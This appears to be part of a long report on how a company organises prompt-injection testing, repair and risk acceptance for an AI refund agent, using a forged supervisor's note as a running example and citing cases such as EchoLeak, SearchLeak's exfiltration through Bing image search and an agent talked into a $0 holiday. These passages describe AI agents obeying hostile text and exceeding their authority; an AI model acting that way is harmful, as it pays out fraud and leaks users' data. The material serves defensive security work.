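Speed is the clearest advantage. In April, the engineer learned of the problem while the product manager still remembered why the line was there, and the two of them fixed it before any customer used the new prompt. A central red team would probably never have seen the change.

Engineers can also fix most of what they find, whereas a security tester has to persuade someone else to do it. Engineers' knowledge of the product helps too. Writing a test makes them state exactly what the agent must never do, which may expose a disagreement about the refund policy before an attacker does.

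Stored tests also preserve what the red team learned. Microsoft says that lessons from red teaming tend to stay in individual reports, even though an attack on one agent will often work on another with small changes. Once the forged note is a test, a new engineer who hasn't read the March report will still find out when the problem returns.

### Builders test what they have already thought of

Stored tests can only catch attacks that the retailer's engineers thought to include. RAMPART can reword the forged note in many ways, but if the engineers think of attachments only as photographs of broken vases, they won't write a test that hides instructions in an attachment.

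Some evidence suggests that builders neglect to test for attacks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reviewed the code repositories of AI agents and found mostly conventional regression tests. Tests for attacks through untrusted text, forbidden actions and sequences of tool calls were much less systematic. One of the better projects checks that its software puts a fixed header before other text and rejects suspicious file paths. These tests usefully check the code around the model, but they don't show whether the model would obey a hostile instruction inside a permitted file. The study could understate how much teams test for attacks, since some may keep those tests outside the repositories it reviewed.

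Practitioners in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues also relied heavily on informal checks. Twelve of the 19 described trying out the system without a fixed plan, which they considered an essential first step. Thirteen described automated tests, but they often found the standard measures "bordering on useless" for a finished product. That complaint is partly an argument for tests like the forged note, which check a specific action instead of scoring the text's general quality. The interviews also suggest that many teams would be starting with little experience.

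Automated testing still needs people who think like attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that PyRIT helped their team cover more risks, but they still needed human judgement to choose priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. They also warn that a repair can introduce new risks. A product team that reruns only its old tests after changing the refund prompt could miss a problem the change created. Unlike an independent security team, it also has a release date to meet.

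### Security supplies attacks, engineers run them

The retailer's security team can supply attacks and review the tests, while its product engineers connect the tests to the agent, run them and make the repairs. Microsoft presents RAMPART as a companion to dedicated red teaming. In a November 2025 post, it described an AI Red Teaming Agent that offers PyRIT's attack strategies through Foundry, its platform for building AI products. A product team can therefore use attacks developed by specialists without having to assemble the toolkit itself.

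At the retailer, the security team could maintain a shared collection of attacks for the refund agent, the product-search assistant and the meeting summariser. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns, and this collection would fill that gap. Each product team would supply its own adapter and define its own forbidden actions, since a forged approval might trigger a refund in one system and reveal private meeting notes in another.

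When security staff review a test, they should check that it fails on a deliberately weakened agent, that the adapter reports the relevant actions, and that the number of runs suits the possible loss. They should also spend some time attacking the product without looking at the existing tests, because a reviewer who starts from those tests may adopt the engineers' assumptions.

The two teams also need to agree on when the tests run. vsriramdas suggests that developers run quick scans while they work and that a technical lead or architect decides when a change justifies a full scan. That saves time, but the lead has to recognise a risky change, and the line about colleagues' approvals looked harmless. The forged-note test is small enough to run on every prompt change, so the lead only has to decide when to run the larger collection.

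New attacks that the security team adds to the tests will sometimes fail a build when the product team has changed nothing. If security adds 30 attacks and two succeed against the refund agent, an engineer can't release even a spelling correction. NHIMG recommends marking each test as blocking or informational. The retailer could treat new attacks as informational for the first week while an engineer checks the failures, and let security make an attack blocking immediately if criminals are already using it.

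## From a failed test to a fix or a blocked release

Suppose that in June the retailer's engineers switch a test copy of the refund agent to the supplier's new model, and the forged supervisor's note produces a refund in 9 of 50 runs. Checking whether the failure is real takes about an hour. An engineer looks in the refund log to confirm that the payments went through, reads a few of the conversations and runs the same note on the old model. If the old model issues a refund in only 1 of 50 runs, the new one is probably worse.

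Deciding who should repair it takes longer, because at least four repairs would help and each one falls to different people.

### Four repairs and who pays for them

| Repair | Who makes it | Who bears the cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose another model, or retrain it if the company can | ML team | The ML team, which repeats its quality tests, and customers if answers get worse | Other wordings that fool the replacement |
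| Filter tickets before the agent reads them | Platform or security team | Customer service, which handles genuine tickets that the filter holds back | Notes that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Have a person approve refunds | Product team | Customer service, and customers who wait longer | Approvals that staff give without reading |
| Watch for odd refunds and respond | Security team | The security team, and the refund budget until someone reacts | The refunds that alert the team |

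Approval is the most dependable of these, but it defeats much of the purpose of the retailer's agent. If the agent pays 400 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, staff spend more than 13 hours a day on approvals. The product team could require approval only for claims that staff can't check against the courier's record, such as a broken vase. If those make up a tenth of refunds, approvals take 80 minutes a day.

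Tenable, a security company, showed what can happen without such a check. It built a test agent that handled travel bookings without human involvement, and a few simple prompts brought the price of a holiday down to $0.

Any repair also has to leave genuine refunds working. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 41 flaws in open-source software that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. They had 20 combinations of AI repair tool and model write patches, then tested whether each patch stopped the attack and whether the software still worked. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two kinds of test. At the retailer, either the forged note would still work or the customer with the broken vase couldn't get a refund. Human engineers may do better. Only seven of the 41 flaws involved an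 agent misusing its tools, while nearly half involved software that ran code or expressions the model had written.

Some flaws take several rounds to fix. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, in April 2025 and found further problems around it in May. In a later attack, SearchLeak, the security company Varonis got past a rule limiting which websites Copilot could contact by sending stolen data through Bing's image search, which the rule allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaws Varonis had used, but UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* argues that the underlying problem remains.

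### Why a finding can circulate without a fix

At the retailer, the finding might go unfixed for a month even though each reply is reasonable. The security team sends it to the ML team because the model obeyed the note. The ML team replies that it can't retrain a rented model and forwards the report to the supplier, which answers two weeks later that customers are responsible for their own tools. When asked to add an approval step, the product team suggests a filter instead. The security team tries one and finds that it misses half the reworded notes.

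*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists eight groups that may be responsible for a fix, from data engineers to compliance officers. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Benny Lakunishok, who runs the security company Zero Networks, blames this spread of responsibility for slow fixes. Adrian Furtuna, who runs Pentest-Tools.com, adds that developers often have no established method for fixing prompt injection, so they hesitate even when they accept that the problem is serious.

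In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann puts most of the blame on the models, saying that security staff often can't fix a model's flaws directly. This explains why the cause of a failure persists better than it explains why the damage continues. Cobalt's 2025 report describes four anonymous cases, and nearly all the repairs it recommends are in the software around the model. Cobalt recommended tighter permissions for a financial tool that a tester had prompted to exceed its authority, and access to fewer data fields for a fraud detection model that leaked personal data. Four chosen cases can't represent all the others, but they suggest that many companies could limit the harm without waiting for a supplier to fix the model.

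It therefore makes sense to send a finding first to whoever can limit the damage soonest, even if another team's component caused it. For the forged note, that is the product team, which can require approvals the same day. Evidence from ordinary software supports this. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models find software flaws, reports that most flaws sent in bulk to outside maintainers went unfixed, while three vendors that scanned their own code said they had shipped many times more fixes than before.

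One person should also stay responsible for the finding until it is closed, whichever team is fixing it. Otherwise, the security team may be blamed for a problem it can't fix. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), 78% of security practitioners expected their company to blame their team for an AI incident.

### What a severity rating measures

Companies use severity ratings to decide what to repair first. Microsoft, for example, says it always gives priority to flaws in its online services that it rates Important or Critical. It published a separate scale for AI in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). On that scale, the rating of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains:

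- **Critical:** the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything.
- **Important:** the attacker can do the same, but only if a user clicks something or otherwise takes part.
- **Content-related issue:** the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft assesses these cases separately, under its responsible AI principles.

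Getting a model to reveal its standing instructions is out of scope altogether.

The forged note is hard to place on this scale. The agent takes a privileged action without anyone clicking anything, which suggests a rating of Critical. But the attacker writes from their own account and takes the retailer's money, not another user's. An engineer who reads the wording literally could decide that the attack affects no other user and call it a content-related issue. The finding would then go to people who mostly deal with offensive or misleading replies.

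According to TecnetOne, a technology vendor, Microsoft declined to treat some reported Copilot behaviours as vulnerabilities, partly because the effects stayed within the user's own session. That rule is sensible when a chatbot only reveals its instructions to the user. But the forged note also stays within the attacker's own session, and it costs the retailer $150. A company that adopts Microsoft's severity scale should add a category for attacks that cost the company money.

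Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, but its table gives no success rates. If an attack works 18% of the time, the attacker needs five or six tickets on average to get one refund. At 2%, they need 50, and the security team is far more likely to notice 50 tickets about one parcel. A fix that only lowers the success rate is therefore more useful if someone is watching for repeated claims.

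### How many AI findings companies fix

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) has the newest figures on repairs. It analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt carried out over five years. Cobalt sells these tests, so it benefits when readers worry about unfixed flaws. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings in tests of AI applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%, according to Cobalt.

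Testers also rated 32% of the findings in AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Since 38.4% of the high-risk AI findings were fixed, about 20 of every 100 findings in an AI application were high-risk and still open. Cobalt says that two high-risk AI flaws stay open for each one fixed, but its fix rate gives a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. This figure is not directly comparable with the 38%, which apparently pools findings from all organisations, so a few customers with many unfixed flaws could lower it. The data come from Cobalt's platform, so a fix that a customer never recorded there would presumably count as an open finding.

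The 38% fix rate covers every serious flaw that testers found in AI applications, including ordinary ones, so it isn't specific to prompt injection either. In 2024, the most common finding in these tests was SQL injection, at 19.4%. Now it is prompt injection, at 37.6%. If customers still fix ordinary flaws at something like the usual rate, they must be fixing prompt injections less than 38% of the time.

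Among the high-risk AI flaws that customers fixed, the median repair took 36 days, up from 19 a year earlier. Cobalt says customers used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on harder ones, which need design changes or help from a supplier. That could be right. If customers fixed 21 of 100 flaws in the first year and 38 of 100 in the second, and the extra 17 were the slowest, the median would move from the 11th-fastest repair to about the 19th, even if no easy repair took longer than before. But the median would also rise if every repair had slowed down. The comparison is also a little uncertain, because Cobalt called the 19 days a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026.

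The half-life, the time an organisation takes to fix half of its findings, is a better measure because it includes findings that are still open. For high-risk findings of all kinds, it was 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 days for the worst. Customers have fixed fewer than half of their AI findings, so on a simple count, AI findings as a group have not reached their half-life.

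Fix rates for ordinary software are not high either. Cobalt's customers fixed 52% of findings across all types and severities. *SoK* cites Verizon's estimate that organisations fully repaired 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

### Deadlines and escalation

Microsoft's AI severity table sets no deadlines, so a company that adopts it must set its own. Organisations often aim to fix high-risk findings within seven days, but the median organisation takes 39 days, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). Among practitioners, 77% called meeting deadlines a struggle, compared with 37% of executives.

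In Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), organisations with a strategic testing programme met a three-day deadline for repairing flaws 45% of the time, compared with 6% for those that tested ad hoc. Cobalt attributes the difference to the programmes, but they may explain only part of it, because a company with enough engineers to repair flaws quickly can also more easily afford continuous testing.

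Even three days can be too long. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that attackers now exploit ordinary software flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. Someone can also try a forged note without waiting for anyone to publish a flaw.

The retailer could therefore set two deadlines for any failure on the live agent. The product team would get one day to limit the damage, perhaps by sending all disputed refunds to staff, and the company would get 30 days to fix the flaw. The 30-day count should not restart when one team passes the finding to another. Otherwise, three teams could each meet a 30-day target while the flaw stays open for 90 days.

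Escalation means passing an overdue finding to someone with more authority, who must be able to direct every team involved. Escalating from the security team to the CISO doesn't solve the problem, because the CISO can't change the product team's schedule either. At the retailer, the head of operations could decide whether customer service should absorb the approvals or the product team should postpone another feature.

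### Pressure on the people who find problems

A company may also avoid repairs by discouraging its testers. Of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 described testing after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. At that stage, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch.

One tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was hinting that the blue team should win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". In the weather project whose leaders ordered the attacks to stop, the testers had generated fake disasters and had also reached the systems behind the AI and paused the sensors connected to it. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

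Both accounts come from testers at outside firms, who may face more pressure than a company's own staff because their firms depend on clients for work. But an engineer who tested a virtual fitting app inside a technology company also described tension, including a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

Testers often had little standing in these disputes. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a basic design flaw has to persuade much more senior people to redo their work, and perhaps to admit a mistake.

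Some organisations tested only what regulators were likely to check. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would pursue the worst offender. A retailer that took this approach could pass every required test and still pay out on the forged note.

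In another case, a manager told testers to use their imagination instead of repeating published attacks, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed those. This is risky because an attack that has stopped working can work again on a new model, as the forged note did.

Other interviewees worked more closely with the people who fixed problems. Some wrote suggestions for the relevant departments or identified where in the product to make a fix. This probably speeds up fixes, but one interviewee warned that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws in predictable places.

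The study has clear limits as evidence about security testing in companies. Ren and colleagues recruited the interviewees through social networks and referrals. All of them worked in China, five were university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Much of the interviewees' work concerned harmful content, such as biased or pornographic output, and the study excluded two people whose testing didn't concern harm to users. Managers might take refund fraud more seriously, since the company loses the money. The interviews show how pressure on testers can work, but not how common it is.

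### Reports, waivers and blocked releases

Such pressure matters most when a failed test leads only to a report. A company can also make the test a release gate, which holds back a change until the test passes. Some gates allow a waiver, a formal decision to release the change anyway.

| Arrangement | Who has the power | What delay costs | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | The product manager, who can release anyway | Nothing, unless the manager chooses to wait | Release first and read the report later |
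| Gate with waivers | Whoever can sign a waiver | The time needed for a repair or a signature | Sign routinely, or let old waivers run on |
| Gate that blocks | Whoever writes the tests and sets the thresholds | Every day until the agent passes, including days lost to false alarms | Loosen the test, lower the severity rating, or make the change by a route without a gate |

An advisory report works if the product manager has time to act on it. Cobalt says companies often bring in security teams late and press them to approve a release quickly, which leads to laxer decisions about risk. It offers no figures, but the interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest the same.

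If the product manager wants to launch with the forged note still working in 18% of runs, somebody with authority has to sign a waiver, which at least leaves a record. The waiver should name the model version, the measured rate and an expiry date. Otherwise, the retailer may still be relying a year later on a waiver for a model that no longer exists.

A blocking gate is strongest when someone outside the company controls it. The fitting app's early test results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, and the product director could not overrule Apple. Those tests included heavy traffic and weak network connections as well as tricky questions, so the gate covered more than security. A gate inside the retailer is weaker because a director who can't waive a test may still be able to have someone rewrite it.

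Blocking can also cost more than the fraud it prevents. Suppose the supplier will withdraw the old model in two weeks and the new one still fails. If the retailer blocks the new model, it will soon have no agent, and staff will have to handle 400 refunds a day by hand. At five minutes each and $25 an hour, that would cost about $830 a day. Each forged ticket costs the retailer an average of $27 (18% of $150), so the fraud would cost less until attackers filed about 31 forged tickets a day. They might well file that many once word spread that the trick worked.

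A cheaper choice for the retailer than either of these is to release the new model but require approval before it pays disputed refunds. The 80 minutes of staff time would cost about $33 a day, and the agent could keep answering questions and paying refunds that the courier's record supports. A gate on individual tools is also easier to defend when a launch is due, because the product manager temporarily loses one function instead of the whole release.

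A release gate won't catch a change that the supplier makes without notice, because the retailer isn't releasing anything. So the nightly test must be connected to the refund tool's settings, so that a confirmed failure sends disputed refunds to staff before the morning's tickets arrive.

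## Who accepts the risk that remains

By late August, the retailer's engineers have repaired the refund agent's prompt again. They test it with 20 wordings of the forged supervisor's note, ten runs each, and the agent pays out in 4 of the 200 runs. Even if another repair brought the count to zero, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%. That limit would apply only to the notes the engineers tried, on one version of the model and the prompt, and they can't calculate a failure rate for attacks they haven't thought of.

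The retailer could remove this risk by taking away the refund tool, but the agent would lose much of its value. If the agent keeps the tool, somebody has to decide that the remaining risk is worth taking. Companies can make this decision without noticing, for instance when an engineer picks a pass threshold for a test.

### Operating, advising and accepting

The person who operates a protection keeps it working. At the retailer, the people in this role include the engineer who maintains the refund limit and the customer service staff who approve disputed claims. An adviser estimates how large a risk is and suggests how to reduce it. The risk owner has the authority to accept the risk and is accountable for the outcome.

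A team can do more than one of these jobs. The security team operates a protection when it runs a filter on incoming tickets, and it advises when it reviews the agent's tests. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) makes a similar distinction for legal departments. A legal team that is responsible for compliance shares the managers' responsibility for risk, while one that only writes opinions supports the managers.

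People can mistake one of these jobs for another, as with the new model that the ML team "evaluated and approved". If the security team approves the agent after a review, the product manager may think that security has accepted the risk of fraud, even though nobody has compared the likely losses with the benefits.

### Why the business leader usually signs

The usual view is that the business leader who gains from the product should accept its risks, with the security team advising. The leader controls the budget and schedule, and can weigh losses from fraud against the harm from slow refunds. The security team gets little credit for quick refunds, so it would probably refuse some risks that the company ought to take. A product manager would also have less reason to reduce a risk that another department had accepted.

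At the retailer, the head of operations should accept the remaining risk, because that person runs customer service, pays for refunds and can tell the product team to change its plans. The product manager can't order customer service to take on more approvals, so would be accepting a risk without controlling one of the main ways to reduce it.

Deloitte, a consultancy, recommended something similar in 2026. Each important use of AI would have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees risk, with one person accountable for the outcome. The CISO would help define the controls without becoming the default owner. Deloitte sells advice on managing AI, and its survey of 662 senior technology leaders doesn't test whether the arrangement works. Only 49% of the organisations surveyed had a CISO, although all had revenues of at least $1 billion, so at many companies someone else would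 have to help define the controls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made the same idea a formal rule. Under its 2018 *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which mainly serves federal agencies, only a senior executive called the authorizing official can accept a system's security and privacy risks. A representative may handle all the preparation but can't make or sign the decision. The official usually controls the system's budget or runs the operations that depend on it.

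The system owner assembles the evidence, an assessor rates the weaknesses, and an executive who sees risks across the whole organisation advises the official on how this risk fits with the others. The official can then accept the risk, ask for more repairs or refuse to let the system run. The official also decides how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy. This is a weak point, because an official who wants to launch the system has a reason to choose an assessor who won't object.

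### When the signatory gains and others lose

The argument for having the business leader accept the risk depends on that person bearing the losses as well as the gains. Schuett cites banking research which found that people who took risks often had incentives to put profit first. If the head of operations earned a bonus for cutting staff time while the finance department covered the fraud losses, almost any risk would look acceptable to the head of operations. Charging those losses to the operations budget would help.

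The signatory may also not understand the risk. The head of operations doesn't need to know how a language model processes a ticket, but does need to know how often the attack works, how much it could cost and what would make it worse. An attack that works only 2% of the time still yields an average of one refund per 50 tickets, and a script could file 50 tickets in minutes.

Good advice depends on complete information, but product staff may show only the results they like. NIST's rule for retesting a repaired system would help, because it has assessors add the new findings and leave the original ones unchanged. The head of operations would see June's 9 refunds in 50 runs next to August's 4 in 200, and could ask why anyone expects the improvement to last.

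Harm to other people is a harder problem. When the forged note works, the retailer loses the money. But if the agent could also change delivery addresses, an attacker might redirect another customer's parcel, and the head of operations would be accepting a risk for someone who had no say in it. The refund budget would show little of the harm to that customer, and none of the harm to customers whose honest claims are rejected because the prompt is too strict.

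NIST tells the authorizing official to consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency itself, but this still relies on the official's conscience. A company can go further by limiting which risks each person may accept. The retailer might let the head of operations accept the risk of financial losses to the company, but require the chief executive's agreement for any risk that falls mainly on customers. A company could also forbid anyone from accepting certain risks. Microsoft, for example, has a category of restricted uses for which its teams may not deploy another company's AI application.

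So the business leader is a good choice when the company bears the loss, as it does with forged refunds, but a much weaker one when customers do.

### Outside checks on the decision

NIST's newer guidance for AI is less definite about who signs. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes outcomes for companies to aim at and isn't a checklist. Three of its provisions bear on residual risk:

- **GOVERN 2** asks companies to document roles, train people for them and have executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.
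- **MEASURE 1.3** calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers.
- **MANAGE 1.4** asks companies to document the residual risks to users and to other organisations that acquire the system.

In GOVERN 1.5, NIST also asks companies to plan how often they will review their risk management and to define who is responsible for it. A retailer that followed all these provisions would have an independent test, a written record and a review date. It would still have to decide who signs for the remaining risk, because "executive leadership" could mean one person or a committee. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

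The three lines of defence model, common in banking, is more specific about who checks whom. The first line consists of the managers who provide a product and manage its risks. The second line supports them with expertise and also monitors and challenges their work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. In Schuett's version for AI companies, responsibility starts with the manager of each AI product and rises to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting that top responsibility between executives because this can dilute it. NIST, however, allows two officials to authorise a system jointly if they document their agreement.

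At the retailer, the head of operations and the product team would form the first line, with security and legal staff in the second. An internal auditor might pick an expired risk acceptance and check whether staff went back to approving refunds by hand. The auditor could also hire a red team to look for risks that the other two lines missed. These checks would be useful to non-executive directors, since they work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

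Schuett wrote about companies that develop advanced AI, and was more concerned with harm to society than with losses to the companies. The division of roles should carry over to a retailer, but a small one may have no internal auditor. The model also has well-known weaknesses: advisers may be too close to the managers they are meant to challenge, or know too little to challenge them. Having three lines can also give a false sense of security. Schuett quotes critics who warn that putting several people in charge leaves no one really in charge.

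Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full model reduces risk, and the model's popularity isn't good evidence that it does. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but that figure excludes respondents who had never heard of it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In one survey of multinational companies in Germany, with 37 respondents, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But managers who have just passed an audit may feel safer even if their risk hasn't fallen.

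### Release reviews at Microsoft

In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes how specialists review AI releases but doesn't name the person who accepts the remaining risk. The company's Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on high-impact uses, and product and assessment teams check that the risks have been identified, measured and reduced. For two image models, the assessment teams reviewed the test results at every release checkpoint.

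The developers of one of those models, MAI-Image-1, found that it might draw children when a prompt, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", didn't ask for them. They made the safety filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless images. Microsoft considered this a reasonable trade-off, given how serious the risks to children were. Somebody must have decided how many harmless images to block and how much risk to leave, but Microsoft doesn't say who.

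Microsoft also runs a web agent that answers customers' questions about its products and prices. The teams responsible halt deployment if automated tests show that its answers don't meet set standards. Whoever sets those standards therefore decides in advance how many bad answers customers will see.

Microsoft reviews about ten generative AI releases per working day, while the council led by its president and its chief technology officer holds oversight meetings quarterly, so most risk acceptance must happen below senior executives. Microsoft's new rules for using other companies' AI applications require a written record of the residual risk and the reasons for going ahead, but they assign this to "teams".

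Microsoft is more precise about its most capable models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive a written case that the model's risk is low or medium after protections, that its benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the protections and documentation allow safe deployment. They must also judge whether staff prepared this case in good faith.

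NIST would not allow a delegate to accept the remaining risk. A delegate may know the model better than a busy executive does, but may also work more closely with the people who want to release it. If a company allows delegation, the record should at least name the delegate.

### What a company can pass to its supplier

The retailer rents its model, so it might hope the supplier will take on some of the residual risk. Many companies are in a similar position. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of the technology leaders said they had come to rely more on vendors over the past year.

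A supplier can take responsibility for its own work. The retailer can ask it to secure its servers, test the model against common attacks, share the results, keep a fixed version of the model available and give notice before changing the model. A contract could make the supplier pay if it breaks one of these promises. NIST recommends formal agreements that state which parts of a system each side protects. Such an agreement would help when the retailer and the supplier disagree about a failure.

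The supplier can't decide whether the retailer should accept a given level of refund fraud. It doesn't know the refund policy, didn't choose to connect the model to a payment tool and can't see which customers suffer. Compensation from the supplier might cover some of the lost money, but it wouldn't undo the harm to a customer whose parcel went to a thief.

Microsoft takes this position as a supplier. Its guidance for advanced models identifies residual risks that depend on how people use a model, and leaves further testing and protection to whoever builds the model into a product. This suits Microsoft, which sells AI models and would prefer not to answer for every customer's product, but it applies much the same rule when it is the customer. Its teams have to read the developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own intended use and likely misuse, and record the risks that remain.

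Under NIST's "authorization to use" for rented services, a senior official at the customer organisation signs a statement accepting the risk of using the service. The official can also list events that would trigger a new review of the provider. They have the same responsibility as an official who authorises a system the organisation runs itself. In federal agencies, the official must be a government employee, so a contractor can't make the decision.

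### One accountable person for each task

Companies often record such decisions in a responsibility matrix. The common RACI format shows who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for the result, and whom to consult or inform. The Cloud Security Alliance uses RACI matrices in its guidance on organisational responsibilities for AI. A matrix can still leave accountability unclear if it lists three people as accountable, or a department that no particular person answers for.

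For the refund agent, four people could answer for all seven tasks:

| Task | Accountable person | Who helps | What this person can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose threats | Product security engineer | Product manager and fraud staff | Drop a threat that has already cost the company money |
| Write tests | Test owner, a named product engineer | Security supplies attacks, the product manager defines a wrongful refund, and the ML team advises on the number of runs | Change the refund policy |
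| Run tests | Test owner | ML engineers, who start a run after a model change if the automation fails | Skip a run to meet a launch date |
| Triage failures | Product security engineer | Test owner and ML engineers | Decide that the company will live with a failure |
| Fix the problem | Product manager | Product engineers, the ML team and the supplier | Lower the severity rating or close the finding |
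| Accept what remains | Head of operations | Security advises, and finance checks the loss estimate | Accept a loss above $50,000 or a risk that falls mainly on customers |
| Maintain or retire tests | Test owner | The product manager confirms changes in policy | Delete a test or loosen a threshold |

The last column matters because every person in the table has a reason to bend the rules, including the head of operations, who wants to save staff time. In a start-up, one founder might have to hold several of these roles. Even then, someone else should run the tests and report the results.

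The ML team isn't accountable for any task because this retailer rents its model. A company that trained its own would probably make the head of the ML team accountable for repairing the model.

More people should be allowed to stop the agent than to accept its risks. Deloitte suggests recording who can pause a system as well as who can approve it. The retailer could let any on-call engineer switch off automatic refunds, since a mistaken pause wastes only some staff time. Only the head of operations could approve switching them back on with a known weakness.

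### The retailer's risk acceptance record

Since June, staff have approved all disputed refunds, about 40 a day. Suppose 30 of them are for $50 or less and average $30. If the agent paid these without approval, staff would save an hour a day, or about $25. The August tests used claims of this size.

The head of operations can compare that saving with the likely losses from fraud. If attackers file ten forged tickets a day for $50 each and 2% succeed, the retailer loses $10 a day. At 5%, the top of the confidence interval, it loses $25, which cancels the saving. The average could also be misleading. If all four refunds in the August tests had come from the same wording, an attacker who found that wording could expect to succeed about four times in ten. The record should therefore include the results for each wording.

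These estimates depend on guesses about attackers, so the maximum loss should be set by limits that hold whatever the model does. The refund tool could stop automatic payments of disputed claims once they reach $1,200 in a day. Genuine claims come to about $900 on an ordinary day, which leaves room for $300 of fraud. But an attacker who files early could use up the whole allowance, and genuine customers would then have to wait for staff. The maximum loss is therefore $1,200 a day, or $36,000 over 30 days. Stealing that much would take 720 customer accounts, because the tool pays each account only once in that period.

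| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may pay disputed claims of up to $50 without staff approval |
| What the engineers tested | The exact versions of the model, prompt and refund tool, on 28 August |
| Measured failure rate | 4 of 200 runs, or 2% (95% interval: 0.8% to 5.0%); none of the 20 wordings worked more than once |
| Earlier result | 9 of 50 runs in June, before the latest repair |
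| Maximum loss | $36,000 |
| Compensating limits, all in code | $50 per claim; one automatic payment per account in 30 days; $1,200 a day in total |
| Security's advice | Accept for 30 days, and try new wordings every week |
| Signatory | The head of operations, by name |
| Valid | 1 to 30 September |
| Events that void it | A new model version; a change to the prompt, the refund tool or its limits; five or more refunds in one night's 50 test runs; more than ten suspected forged tickets in a day; nightly tests that stop running |
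| If void or expired | Staff approve every disputed claim |

NIST expects an authorisation to contain the decision, its conditions, an end date or review schedule, and any events that should prompt a review. The rates and dollar amounts are additions for the refund agent. Without them, the head of operations would be signing a statement that some risk exists, with no indication of its size.

The trigger of five refunds a night is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, chance alone would void the record about once in 300 nights, which gives a 9% chance of a false alarm during the month. If the rate returned to June's 18%, the first night's test would have a 96% chance of catching it. If the rate rose to 5%, there would be an even chance of voiding the record within about a week.

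NIST lets an organisation drop the end date if its monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed. The retailer should keep the date, because its nightly tests mostly repeat attacks it already knows. Before each renewal, the security team could spend a day trying new attacks on the agent.

Separately accepted risks can also add up to more than anyone intended. If the retailer accepted a possible loss of $36,000 on each of five products, the total would be $180,000, even though each decision was within the head of operations' $50,000 limit. Someone in finance should keep a list of all current acceptances and report the total to the chief executive.

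If the supplier changes the model while the head of operations is on holiday, the record becomes void. Staff then do an extra hour of approvals a day until the head of operations returns, so nobody else needs to sign in a hurry.

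## Budgets and staffing

The head of operations accepted the risk of small refund frauds on the understanding that tests would run every night, so those tests need a budget. It has to cover the people who write tests and triage failures, the supplier's charges for model calls in each run, tools, and outside testers. Tools can be the cheapest item, since Microsoft gives away RAMPART and PyRIT, but an engineer still has to connect them to the agent.

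### Which budget pays

Most large companies apparently pay for AI security from their general security budget. Pentera (2026), which sells automated security testing, surveyed 300 senior IT and security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025. It found that 78% of the companies paid for AI security from a broader security budget, and only 1% had a separate budget line for it. The other 21% had no budget for it but expected to add one within a year.

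Other surveys found that dedicated budgets were much more common. Thales (2026), which sells data security, surveyed 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries and found that 30% of organisations had a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20% a year earlier, while 53% used existing security budgets. Storm, Bartus and Wang surveyed only 45 security leaders for *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security* and found that 78% had a dedicated budget, mostly between $100,000 and $1 million. Their venture capital firm, Felicis, invests in AI security start-ups.

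Chance can't explain gaps this large, even with 45 respondents, but the wording of the survey questions might explain part of them. A company that sets aside $500,000 for AI within its application security budget could tell Thales that it has a dedicated budget and tell Pentera that AI belongs to a broader category. Felicis may also have reached people who were already shopping for AI security products.

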